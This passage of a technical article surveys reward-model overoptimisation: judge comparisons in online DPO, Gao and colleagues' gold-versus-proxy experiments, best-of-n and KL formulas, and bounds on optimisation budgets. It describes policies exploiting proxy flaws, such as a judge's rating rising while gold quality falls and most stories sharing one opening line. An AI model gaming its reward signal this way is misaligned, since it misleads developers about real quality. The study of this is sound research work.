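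The team then used each judge to train a policy with an online form of DPO. At every step, the current policy generated two stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and training moved the policy towards the preferred one. The judge therefore kept receiving new text from a changing policy, which would not have happened in the PPE experiment. Every ten steps, for about 460 steps, the team saved new stories, which the gold judge later compared. They converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of comparisons and a 400-point lead means winning 91%.

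The reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed pairs at every size, but training with the answer-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight settings.

| Policy parameters | Judge parameters | Lead of the answer-only judge's policy (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
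| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, and five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. The intervals come from resampling the gold judge's stored verdicts. Each result uses only one training run per judge, so the intervals don't reflect how much results might vary between runs.

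Policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the others. In one comparison where the policy and the reasoning judge each had 4 billion parameters, the judge's rating of the policy kept rising between steps 320 and 460 while the gold rating fell by 300 points. Larger policies peaked sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, while the two smaller policies were still near their best at the end of training.

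Further training could make a reasoning judge more accurate but worse at training a policy. The team saved a 4-billion-parameter judge at several points as training raised its accuracy from 59.7% to 82.3%. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the final version. This was one small experiment with fewer prompts than the main runs, but it is a good reason to keep earlier versions of a judge.

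Larger judges helped, even when they were already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the average of the five best ratings was 1,467 for an answer-only judge of the same size, 1,513 for one with 8 billion parameters and 1,630 for one with 14 billion. The pattern was less regular for reasoning judges, which averaged 1,488 at 8 billion and 1,437 at 14 billion. The best use of extra parameters depended on the type of judge. A 4-billion answer-only judge with an 8-billion policy scored 1,645, compared with 1,513 when the sizes were swapped. With reasoning judges, the larger judge and smaller policy did better, scoring 1,488 compared with 1,402.

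Raychev and colleagues summarised the ratings with a formula that is linear in the logarithms of the policy's and judge's sizes. With answer-only judges, each doubling of the policy's size is associated with 176 more Elo points and each doubling of the judge's with 136. With reasoning judges, the figures are 119 and 116. The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in these runs, but it is not a scaling law for planning new ones. It uses six fitted constants for 16 results, and the team didn't test it on new results. In every run, either the policy or the judge had 4 billion parameters, so the data can't be used to tell whether the two gains add up when both are larger. The gain from a larger policy also includes any advantage that policy had before training.

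The comparison between the two kinds of judge has other weaknesses. The gold judge belongs to the same model family as all the judges and shares its format with the answer-only ones, so part of the answer-only judges' lead may come from shared preferences. The training methods also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. *R-Align* offers one possible explanation, since it also found that training a judge on verdicts alone often made its reasons worse.

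A second judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared stories from the peak of training in two settings. It preferred those from the answer-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons, which Raychev and colleagues call inconclusive. The result doesn't show which policy is better, but it is evidence against a lead as large as the gold ratings imply. Those ratings imply about 60 wins out of 80, or 75%, well above the second judge's 95% interval of 42% to 63%. In one of the settings, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's policy had the same opening line. The experiment is good evidence that accuracy on fixed pairs can rank judges differently from training results under the same gold judge, but much weaker evidence that training with answer-only judges produces better stories.

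### Checks to run before trusting a benchmark score

A benchmark score is a reasonable basis for a shortlist, particularly for best-of-n. The most relevant scores are usually those on the subset closest to the intended task and on the weakest category that the policy will encounter. The developer can then try the shortlisted models on a few hundred prompts with known answers, increasing the number of candidates up to the planned $n$ and measuring the quality of the responses they pick. Frick and colleagues found that many reward models chose worse programs as the number of candidates grew towards 32, a problem that a developer could not detect from a single accuracy figure.

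For training, the developer should also measure accuracy on the policy's own answers and include plenty of pairs in which both answers are good, because the policy will increasingly write such answers. If the best reward model on the benchmark comes from a different lineage from the policy's, it is worth training a second one from the policy's lineage by the same recipe and comparing the two.

The developer can use the same sample of answers to check whether a reward model's scores are too close together. This takes 10 to 16 answers per prompt. The developer uses one shared set of answers to put the candidate models' scores on a common scale, then calculates each model's variance within each prompt. Training with a model that has high accuracy but unusually low variance is likely to be slow. For a generative judge, the developer should also read the reasons given for about a hundred correct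 verdicts and count how many would still make sense if the formatting and length of the answers changed.

The most informative check is a short training run with each of two or three shortlisted reward models, including an earlier version of any judge trained by reinforcement learning. The developer saves the policy at regular intervals and has people, or a judge from a different model family, compare the answers. About 400 comparisons between two policies give a margin of error of 5 percentage points, compared with 11 points for the 80 comparisons in the story experiment. Repeating one run with a different random seed helps show how much of the difference is due to chance. Reading some of the answers side by side can expose problems that ratings would not show, such as a shared opening line.

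## Measuring overoptimisation with a stand-in for human judgement

Finding the point where optimisation starts to do harm requires measuring answer quality at many levels, from light optimisation to far too much, which is expensive with human judges. Measuring a win rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 400 comparisons, so testing ten reward models at 20 levels of optimisation each would take 80,000. At the $0.67 per label that *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated, these would cost about $54,000. Many of the changes between levels are smaller than 5 percentage points, and detecting them would take even more comparisons. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by replacing the judges with a large reward model, and many later studies of overoptimisation have copied their design.

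### The design of the experiment

The stand-in, or gold model, was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which had learned from human preferences. Within the experiment, its score counts as true quality by definition. The procedure has five steps:

1. A policy writes pairs of answers to the same prompts. In the main experiments it was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human-written answers to InstructGPT's prompts.

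2. The gold model scores both answers, and the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred answer. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 such comparisons and kept back 10,000 for testing.

3. Smaller reward models, the proxies, learn from the other 90,000. They ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

4. Best-of-n or PPO optimises the policy against one proxy, without access to the gold model.

5. Both models score the resulting answers at each level of optimisation, and the experimenter plots the two scores against the policy's distance from its starting point.

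The labels contain no noise, since the answer with the higher gold score is always marked as preferred, however small the difference. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing each label at random from the gold model's predicted preferences, but the results were noisier. Human judges contradict one another, so the experiment leaves out a problem that real reward models have. It measures only the harm that comes from a proxy's limited size and data.

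### Putting both scores on one scale

Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary zero, so the raw scores of two reward models can't be compared directly. Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. A gold reward of 1.0 therefore means answers score one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

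The proxies also needed recalibrating. Their training labels recorded only the winner of each pair and not the margin, so the gaps between their scores were the wrong size. The team computed the gold model's predicted probabilities on held-out pairs, where a score lead of 1.0, for example, gives 73%. They then multiplied each proxy's scores by the constant that made its probabilities best fit the gold model's. After this recalibration, the distance between the proxy and gold curves shows how far the proxy overstates the improvement.

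The team made all these adjustments after the experiments. The adjustments can't have changed the best-of-n results, because multiplying or shifting a proxy's scores keeps them in the same order. The team thinks they made little difference to PPO either, since the optimiser it used adjusts for the overall scale of the reward.

The gold score rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many prompts. On a single prompt it can move erratically, as in the paper's example "What is full of holes but still holds water?", which used a proxy with 12 million parameters. The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55.

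### Estimating best-of-n from one pool of answers

The obvious way to measure best-of-1,000 is to sample 1,000 answers, keep the winner, and repeat the whole process until the average settles. This is wasteful, because each batch yields a single measurement for a single value of $n$. *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a question-answering system that browses the web, gives a better method. The experimenter samples $N$ answers to a prompt once, sorts them from lowest to highest proxy score, and takes a weighted average of their gold scores $g_1,\dots,g_N$:

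$$\hat R_n=\sum_{i=n}^{N} w_i\,g_i\qquad\text{with}\qquad w_i=\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

The weight $w_i$ is the probability that answer $i$ ranks highest in a random batch of $n$ drawn from the $N$ answers. This requires all the other $n-1$ to come from the $i-1$ answers ranked below it. The resulting estimate is the exact average over every possible batch of $n$ and is unbiased.

Suppose four answers, ordered from lowest to highest proxy score, have gold scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5. For $n=2$ there are six possible pairs. The first answer wins none of them and the others win one, two and three respectively, so the estimated gold score is $(0.4+2\times0.9+3\times0.5)/6=0.62$. The estimate is 0.48 for $n=1$, 0.60 for $n=3$ and 0.50 for $n=4$. It falls after $n=2$ because the answer with the highest proxy score does not have the highest gold score.

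When $n=N$, the estimate for each prompt rests on one answer, so the curve is noisiest at its right-hand end, where experimenters look for the decline. Sampling more answers than the largest $n$ of interest reduces the noise, as does using more prompts, but both take a lot of compute. For *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) needed about 700 hours on A100 processors to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts.

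The formula uses the proxy only to rank answers, and at large $n$ nearly all the weight falls on the top few. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that at $n=64$ about half of the winners come from the top 1% of answers by proxy score. Accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly tests how well a proxy performs on those top answers.

### How far best-of-n moves the policy

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n follows from the same ranking. Give each answer a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the policy's answers that score below it. A randomly chosen answer is equally likely to have any rank. The highest of $n$ random ranks has density $nu^{n-1}$, so best-of-n makes an answer of rank $u$ more likely by that factor. Averaging the logarithm of the factor over the winners gives

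$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The reward model doesn't appear in the formula, so every proxy moves the policy equally far at a given $n$. The derivation assumes that no two answers are the same.

Gao and colleagues plotted their results against $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ because KL behaves like the square of a distance. Doubling a small change to the policy roughly doubles its effect on the average score but roughly quadruples the KL. On this scale, 1,000 samples correspond to $d=2.4$ and 60,000 to $d=3.2$.

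### Two fitted curves and their peaks

Different formulas fitted the gold reward under the two methods:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Each combination of method and proxy has its own fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In both formulas, $\alpha$ determines how much the policy gains per unit of distance before errors in the proxy reduce the gain, and $\beta$ determines how quickly those errors reduce it.

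The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, which gives

$$d_{\text{peak}}=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta}\qquad\qquad R_{\text{peak}}=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta}\Big(\alpha-\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big)=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is the position of the peak. For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, which reaches zero when $\log d=\alpha/\beta-1$. At that point the bracket in the formula equals $\beta$, so

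$$d_{\text{peak}}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}\qquad\qquad R_{\text{peak}}=\beta\,d_{\text{peak}}$$

In an invented best-of-n case with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when $d=2.5$, which corresponds to 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples. If the gold scores are normally distributed, 1.25 is higher than about 89% of the starting policy's scores.

| Samples ($n$) | KL (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward |
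|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 12,500 | 8.43 | 2.90 | 1.22 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

More than half of the gain comes from the first four samples, and nearly four fifths from the first 16. Past the peak, taking 43 times as many samples reduces the reward by only 0.09. With a proxy like this, a developer using best-of-n would run out of money long before overoptimisation did serious damage.

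The flat top also makes the peak hard to locate. Dividing the best-of-n formula by $d$ gives a straight line, $R/d=\alpha-\beta d$, so a developer could in principle estimate both constants by measuring quality at two values of $n$. The exact rewards in the table for 16 and 100 samples would recover $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$. But if the measurement at 100 samples were only 0.03 too high, the estimated peak would move from 1,400 samples to about 7,000. Using 7,000 samples lowers the reward only slightly, to within 0.03 of the true maximum.

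Errors in $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have a larger effect in reinforcement learning, where the position of the peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the reward peaks at 1.79 when $d=4.5$, a KL divergence of 20 nats. Lowering $\beta$ by 10%, to 0.36, moves the peak to 35 nats.

### What the formula predicted in advance

The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that Gao and colleagues used it to predict the results between 1,000 and 60,000 samples before measuring them. The test extended $d$ by only about a third, but a wrong formula could easily have given wrong predictions in that range.

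The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. The team fitted it to the early part of each run and checked that it extrapolated to the rest, but they had chosen its form after seeing complete runs, which could explain some of its success.

### How the curves change with the proxy

With the data fixed at 90,000 comparisons, the constants changed smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its size. In reinforcement learning, the same value of $\alpha$ fit every proxy, and only $\beta$ fell as the proxies grew. Larger proxies therefore gave later and higher peaks, and the team could use the trend in the constants to estimate the peak for a proxy of a new size.

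Suppose a proxy ten times as large lowers $\beta$ in the invented best-of-n case from 0.20 to 0.15 and leaves $\alpha$ at 1. The peak reward rises from 1.25 to 1.67, but reaching it would take about 180,000 samples. The reward is already 1.56 at the original 1,400 samples, so most of the gain is available without drawing more. The logarithmic trend can't continue for ever, because it would eventually bring $\beta$ to zero, and a policy would then improve without limit.

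Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size, and optimising against them achieved little. Repeating the data made little difference. With 2,000 comparisons, the test loss was 0.686 after one pass and 0.684 after four, close to the 0.693 of a model that guesses. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons brought it down to 0.655. Above about 2,000 comparisons, every proxy improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

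The threshold may be specific to the models in that experiment. Gao and colleagues mention that some of their other internal results contradicted the finding that larger proxies had no advantage. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, fitted a smooth curve to results from 600 to 300,000 comparisons with an $R^2$ of 0.99, which makes a sharp threshold at 2,000 unlikely.

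Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same test loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through size or data, and found weak evidence for this. Coste and colleagues found a counterexample among five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. The proxy with the highest test loss did not decline under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. The differences in loss were small, so the idea could still hold for larger differences.

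### A larger policy, and a KL penalty

In the only test of policy size, the gold reward of a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL as that of a 1.2-billion-parameter one, although a stronger policy might be expected to exploit a proxy's flaws sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, even though the larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation. The result held with proxies of 12 million and 3 billion parameters, but two policy sizes are too few to show a trend.

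Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies peaked sooner, but they measured in training steps, not nats. The two findings are compatible if larger policies cover the same distance in fewer steps. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the larger, 6-billion-parameter policy had moved less far after the same number of steps.

With a KL penalty, the policy maximises

$$r(x,y)-\lambda\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

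Gao and colleagues varied the penalty weight $\lambda$ and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on the penalty. A run with a heavy penalty followed the same curve as one without, but stopped earlier along it. The penalty therefore had the same effect on quality as stopping the training early. However, it raised the proxy score at any given distance, which widened the gap between apparent and real improvement. For this reason, the team left the penalty out of their other experiments.

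They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how much the policy can change in each update, and this seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty did, for reasons they couldn't explain.

If a penalty is equivalent to early stopping, its weight has to suit the proxy. In Coste and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels, a single proxy needed a weight of 0.2 to keep gold reward from declining, and the policy's final gold reward was then much lower than other methods achieved. Such a weight stops the policy from reaching the peak gold reward. Saving the policy at intervals and choosing among the saved versions avoids guessing the weight, but it requires a trustworthy measure of quality.

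### Comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning

Best-of-n looks far more efficient than reinforcement learning when the two are plotted against KL divergence. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) reported that, in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL divergence of around 10 nats before quality fell.

Much of this difference comes from using KL as the measure. Best-of-n only reweights answers that the starting policy already produces, and its KL grows with the logarithm of $n$. Each reinforcement learning step changes the policy produced by the previous step, and without a penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of this KL comes from changes unrelated to quality. If the starting policy opens one answer in a hundred with "Certainly" and the trained policy always does, that change alone adds 4.6 nats, as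 much as choosing the best of 270 samples.

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more similar. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but it peaked at a higher gold reward. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) had similarly found that, when policies had equal average proxy reward, people rated summaries from best-of-n and PPO about equally, although the PPO policy had moved further in KL. KL is therefore useful for comparing runs of the same method, but not for comparing different methods.

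Another option is to count samples. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) used an automatic check of the objects, colours and positions in a picture to compare an image generator before and after reinforcement learning. One image from the trained model was as likely to be correct as the best of about 8 from the original, chosen by a perfect judge. About 4 were enough for the four fifths of prompts that didn't specify where objects should be, but even 32 were too few for the rest. Samples, unlike nats, convert directly into computation. Bhatnagar estimates that 1,000 processor-hours of training would save computation overall, compared with best-of-16, after about 134,000 prompts.

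### Where the formulas failed

No formula fitted the proxy scores satisfactorily. They looked almost proportional to $d$, but the best-of-n scores curved slightly, and a straight line predicted them badly. Extrapolations to larger distances were too low for both methods. The gold reward was more predictable than the proxy score, which is the one a developer can observe, so a developer can't use the formulas to predict the proxy score at the peak.

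Training on more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less decline, but $\alpha$ and $\beta$ did not change with the amount of data in the clean way they did with proxy size. The team left out its two smallest proxies, which had under 3 million parameters, performed near chance and did not fit the trend.

The reinforcement learning formula must be wrong near the start of training. Its slope, $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, grows without limit as $d$ approaches zero, which would make the first tiny change to the policy infinitely efficient. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ makes the slope finite, but the new formula extrapolated much worse. Replacing $\log d$ with a power of $d$ adds a third constant, and the best-fitting powers were so small that the curve was close to the logarithmic one.

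A more recent theory gives the shape that the curve should have near zero. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, considered an ideal optimiser that reaches the highest possible proxy reward at each KL. They proved that for small changes the true gain is

$$A\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}+B\cdot\mathrm{KL}=A\,d+B\,d^2$$

This is the best-of-n formula with $\alpha=A$ and $\beta=-B$. When gold scores have a standard deviation of 1, $A$ is $\sqrt2$ times the correlation between proxy and gold scores, so $\alpha=1$ in the invented case would correspond to a correlation of 0.71.

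Choi and colleagues tested the formula on human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. In most tests, one rater's scores served as the proxy and the average of the other raters' scores as the gold standard. With constants estimated from 30% of the items, the formula predicted the gain on the rest better than its first term alone did. The tests stopped at a KL of 0.10 nats, below the 0.19 nats of best-of-2. In that range a negative $B$ means that the gains are shrinking, but Choi and colleagues caution that it doesn't predict a fall in the gold score. In a trial with DPO training, the gain was about half what the ideal optimiser would have achieved at the same KL.

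### Repeating the experiment with other models

The original models were private, so others had to rebuild the experiment. Coste and colleagues used open models from the Pythia family. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their proxies had from 7 million to 1.3 billion, and their gold model, trained on human preferences, had 7 billion. They found the same pattern under PPO, with gold scores rising and then falling. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) also reports this pattern under PPO, using a proxy with 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model with 6.7 billion.

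The decline under best-of-n was harder to reproduce. Coste and colleagues struggled to see it at 12,500 samples until they reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. This may be because the decline is small. In the invented case, the reward drops by only 0.03 between the peak and 12,500 samples. Gui and colleagues looked for declines in public pools of 32 answers per prompt, scored by a range of reward models, and found few, all in code generation. A pool of 32 covers just 2.5 nats, so a decline could still appear with more samples, but these results show that many users of best-of-n will never see one.

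Aouad and colleagues updated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. Their gold model comes from the Llama family and their proxies from Qwen, whereas every model in the original experiment was a version of GPT-3.

### How far to trust the gold model

Because the proxy and gold model are related, they may share flaws, and a shared flaw doesn't show up as a decline in the gold score. If both overrate long answers, a policy that learns to ramble will appear to improve. Gao and colleagues list this among the limitations of their design. The real decline could be earlier and steeper than the measured one.

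Such distortions can be large. In Bhatnagar's image experiment, each automatic judge was more favourable than people were to the method whose scorer it resembled. The experiment compared one image from the trained model with the best of 16 from the original model, chosen by a vision-language model. People found the trained model's images correct more often, by 5.5 percentage points. An automatic judge similar to the one used as the training reward put the lead at about twice that, while a judge similar to the model that had picked the best of 16 found no difference.

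Gold models also agree only partly with people. The one in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) predicted 75.2% of held-out human preferences, and the one used by Raychev and colleagues matched 79% of readers' votes. Both figures are for ordinary text, so they don't establish how well the models score answers from a heavily optimised policy, which is what the experiment relies on them to do. *WebGPT* offers a little direct evidence. A second reward model, trained on separate data, predicted human preferences well for best-of-n up to 64 samples, but according to the paper, it would probably score answers too highly at much larger $n$.

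This uncertainty matters less for whether a larger proxy gives a later peak than a smaller one, because the same gold model scores both and its flaws may largely cancel out. The position of the peak in nats is much less likely to carry over to human judges.

### A checklist of measurement errors

- Mistaking noise for a decline. The highest point on a noisy curve is partly luck, so the curve will usually seem to fall after it. Gui and colleagues count a decline only if a 95% interval for the drop excludes zero. With one reward model, accuracy on maths problems fell by 6.0 points between 4 and 256 samples, with an interval of 3.2 to 8.8. In a variant of the test it seemed to fall by 0.8 points after 96 samples, but the interval ran from −0.7 to 2.3. Anyone who uses the curve to set $n$ should choose it on half of the data and measure the benefit on the other half.

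- Extrapolating beyond the pool. A proxy's worst errors may lie among answers too rare to have turned up yet. If they make up one answer in 10,000, a pool of 1,000 will usually miss them. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool can guarantee continued improvement at larger $n$.

- Trusting the KL formula when answers repeat. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, prove that $\log n-(n-1)/n$ is only an upper bound. If a policy has two equally likely answers, the true KL can never exceed 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 10.0 at 60,000 samples. The error is negligible for long answers, which hardly ever recur, but large for questions like "What is the capital of France?". For those it is safer to plot against $n$ or use the paper's own estimator.

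- Estimating a trained policy's KL badly. Coste and colleagues averaged half the square of the log-ratio between the new and old policies, because the plain log-ratio is noisy and can come out negative. Schulman, in a note on such estimators, found the squared version 25% too high at a true KL of 0.5, in an example with two normal distributions. In that example the excess is $\mathrm{KL}^2/2$, so a true value of 10 nats would come out as 60 if the formula were applied to whole answers. The plain average of the log-ratio has no bias, and at 10 nats a thousand answers would bring its standard error down to about 1.4%.

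- Comparing runs only at the end. Raychev and colleagues trained one policy with a specially trained reasoning judge and another with the same model off the shelf. At the last step, the gold model rated the policy from the untrained judge higher, by 542 to 501. The other policy had reached 803 earlier in its run.

- Reading meaning into scores from different scales. Raychev and colleagues computed separate Elo ratings from the proxy's verdicts and the gold model's. A policy rated 800 on both has not earned the same approval from both, and the gap between two such ratings doesn't measure overoptimisation. Scalar scores have the same problem until the experimenter has recentred and recalibrated them.

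- Relying on one proxy per setting. Since proxies that differ only in their random seed can disagree about whether there is a decline at all, a difference between two sizes or two datasets needs several proxies of each kind behind it.

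## Setting the optimisation budget from the amount of preference data

Fitting an overoptimisation curve locates the peak only after someone has optimised past it and measured the results. A developer who has just trained a reward model on $M$ comparisons wants to know in advance how far to optimise against it. Gao and colleagues found no clean relation between the amount of data and their curves. Aouad and colleagues propose that the best gold reward a policy can reach grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$, and that the optimal KL divergence grows as $\log M$. Their experiments support the slow growth in reward, but the KL prediction rests on theory alone, and calculating a budget from it requires a quantity that nobody has measured.

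### Answers as random draws

Aouad and colleagues treat optimisation as a problem of selecting from a large stock of possible answers. The answers' gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and each answer has a probability $p$ of suiting a given prompt. The preference data consist of $M$ comparisons between answers in the stock, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of later prompts.

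The starting policy chooses among the suitable answers without regard to reward, so its average reward is $\mu$. The optimised policy can use the comparisons to choose better, but its KL divergence from the starting policy can't exceed $K$ nats. Whatever algorithm produces it, its average gain over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The smaller of the two quantities in the brackets sets the ceiling, and each has its own proof.

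### Why the KL budget limits the gain

A policy raises its average reward by making good answers more likely, which costs KL. The entropy inequality limits how much it can gain for a given cost. For any function $f$ of the answer,

$$\text{average of } f \text{ under the new policy} \;\le\; K+\log\big(\text{average of } e^{f} \text{ under the starting policy}\big)$$

Let $f=t(r-\mu)$, where $r$ is the gold reward and $t$ is any positive number. Under the starting policy $r$ is normal, so the last term is $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

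$$\text{gain}\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This holds for every $t$, and the right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. At 8 nats this bound is $4\sigma$. Best-of-8,000 with a perfect judge uses about 8 nats and gains about $3.8\sigma$, so a policy with perfect information can come close to it.

This half of the result is older than the half about data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues noticed that the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ during training, and they guessed that this might be an upper limit. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proved the limit for any reward whose tails under the starting policy are no heavier than those of a normal distribution,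 so a better training algorithm can't beat it. If the tails are somewhat heavier, the starting policy produces exceptional answers more often, so the limit rises to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}+cK$, where $c$ depends on the tails.

### Why the number of comparisons limits the gain

$M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. In the model, the comparisons provide no information about any other answer, so choosing an answer that wasn't compared gains nothing on average. Any gain has to come from compared answers that suit the prompt, and there are at most $2pM$ of these on average.

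Suppose a policy knew the exact rewards of $m$ such answers and always took the best. For any positive $t$, the value of $e^{t(r-\mu)}$ for the best answer can't exceed the sum of the same quantity over all $m$ answers, and that sum averages $m\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\text{gain}\le\frac{\log m}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This is the earlier expression with $\log m$ in place of $K$, so the ceiling is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. If the number of suitable answers is random and can be zero, $1+2pM$ replaces $m$.

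The two halves match because picking one of $m$ equally likely answers takes exactly $\log m$ nats. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, had derived the same square root for a different problem, in which an analyst computes many statistics and reports the most striking one. On average, the reported statistic exceeds its true value by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2I}$, where $I$ is the information that the analyst's choice contains about the noise in the data. Picking the largest of $m$ independent normal variables gives $I=\log m$.

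### How close a policy can come

To show that the ceiling has the right form, Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset and a policy that approach it. They take $m=\sqrt{2M}$ answers, rounded down, and compare every pair once, which uses no more than $M$ comparisons. If the labels contain no noise, the result is a complete ranking of the $m$ answers. For each prompt, the policy takes the ranked answers that suit it, draws $e^K$ of them at random (or all of them, if there are fewer), and returns the highest-ranked. This costs at most $K$ nats, and for large numbers the gain approaches

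$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$$

Since $\log\sqrt M$ is half of $\log M$, the ratio of the ceiling to what the construction achieves approaches $\sqrt2$ as $M$ grows. The gap is wider for datasets of realistic size. With 300,000 comparisons and $p=0.01$, the construction ranks 774 answers, of which about 8 suit any one prompt. The best of those 8 is about $1.4\sigma$ above average, while the ceiling from the data is $4.2\sigma$.

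With noisy labels, the policy ranks each answer by the share of its comparisons that it won. The reward lost through ranking errors approaches zero as $m$ grows, but the proven bound on that loss is small only for enormous datasets. If the noise scale equals $\sigma$, the bound drops below one standard deviation at around $10^{35}$ answers. Win rates would probably give a useful ranking with far fewer answers, but the theorem doesn't establish how many fewer.

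### Turning the ceiling into a budget

The two limits on the gain are equal when $K=\log(1+2pM)$. Dropping the constants gives the rule

$$K\approx\log(pM)$$

A smaller budget doesn't use all the information in the comparisons, and a much larger one can't raise the ceiling. With $M=300{,}000$ and $p=0.01$, the product $pM$ is 3,000 and the budget is 8.0 nats. Best-of-$n$ reaches this budget at $n$ of about 8,000, or $n\approx2.7\,pM$ in general.

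The recommended number of samples is therefore proportional to $p$. With $p=0.001$ it would be about 800, and with $p=0.1$ about 80,000. Taken literally, $p$ would be close to zero, since an answer to one prompt hardly ever answers another. Aouad and colleagues describe it as a stylised measure of how well preference data generalises across prompts, and they give no way to estimate it. Even if $p$ were known, the theory would leave a wide range of possible budgets. The construction stops being informative at about 2 nats, or best-of-20, so nobody has proved that 300,000 comparisons can support a budget of 8 nats.

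On prompts with short answers, best-of-$n$ may never use the whole KL budget. Beirami and colleagues show that the usual KL formula overstates the true value by an amount that grows roughly as $\log(n\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the starting policy writes the top-scoring answer. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, best-of-8,000 moves the policy at most 4.6 nats. Reinforcement learning uses KL much faster, so the same budget could stop it far too early.

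### Testing the growth with data

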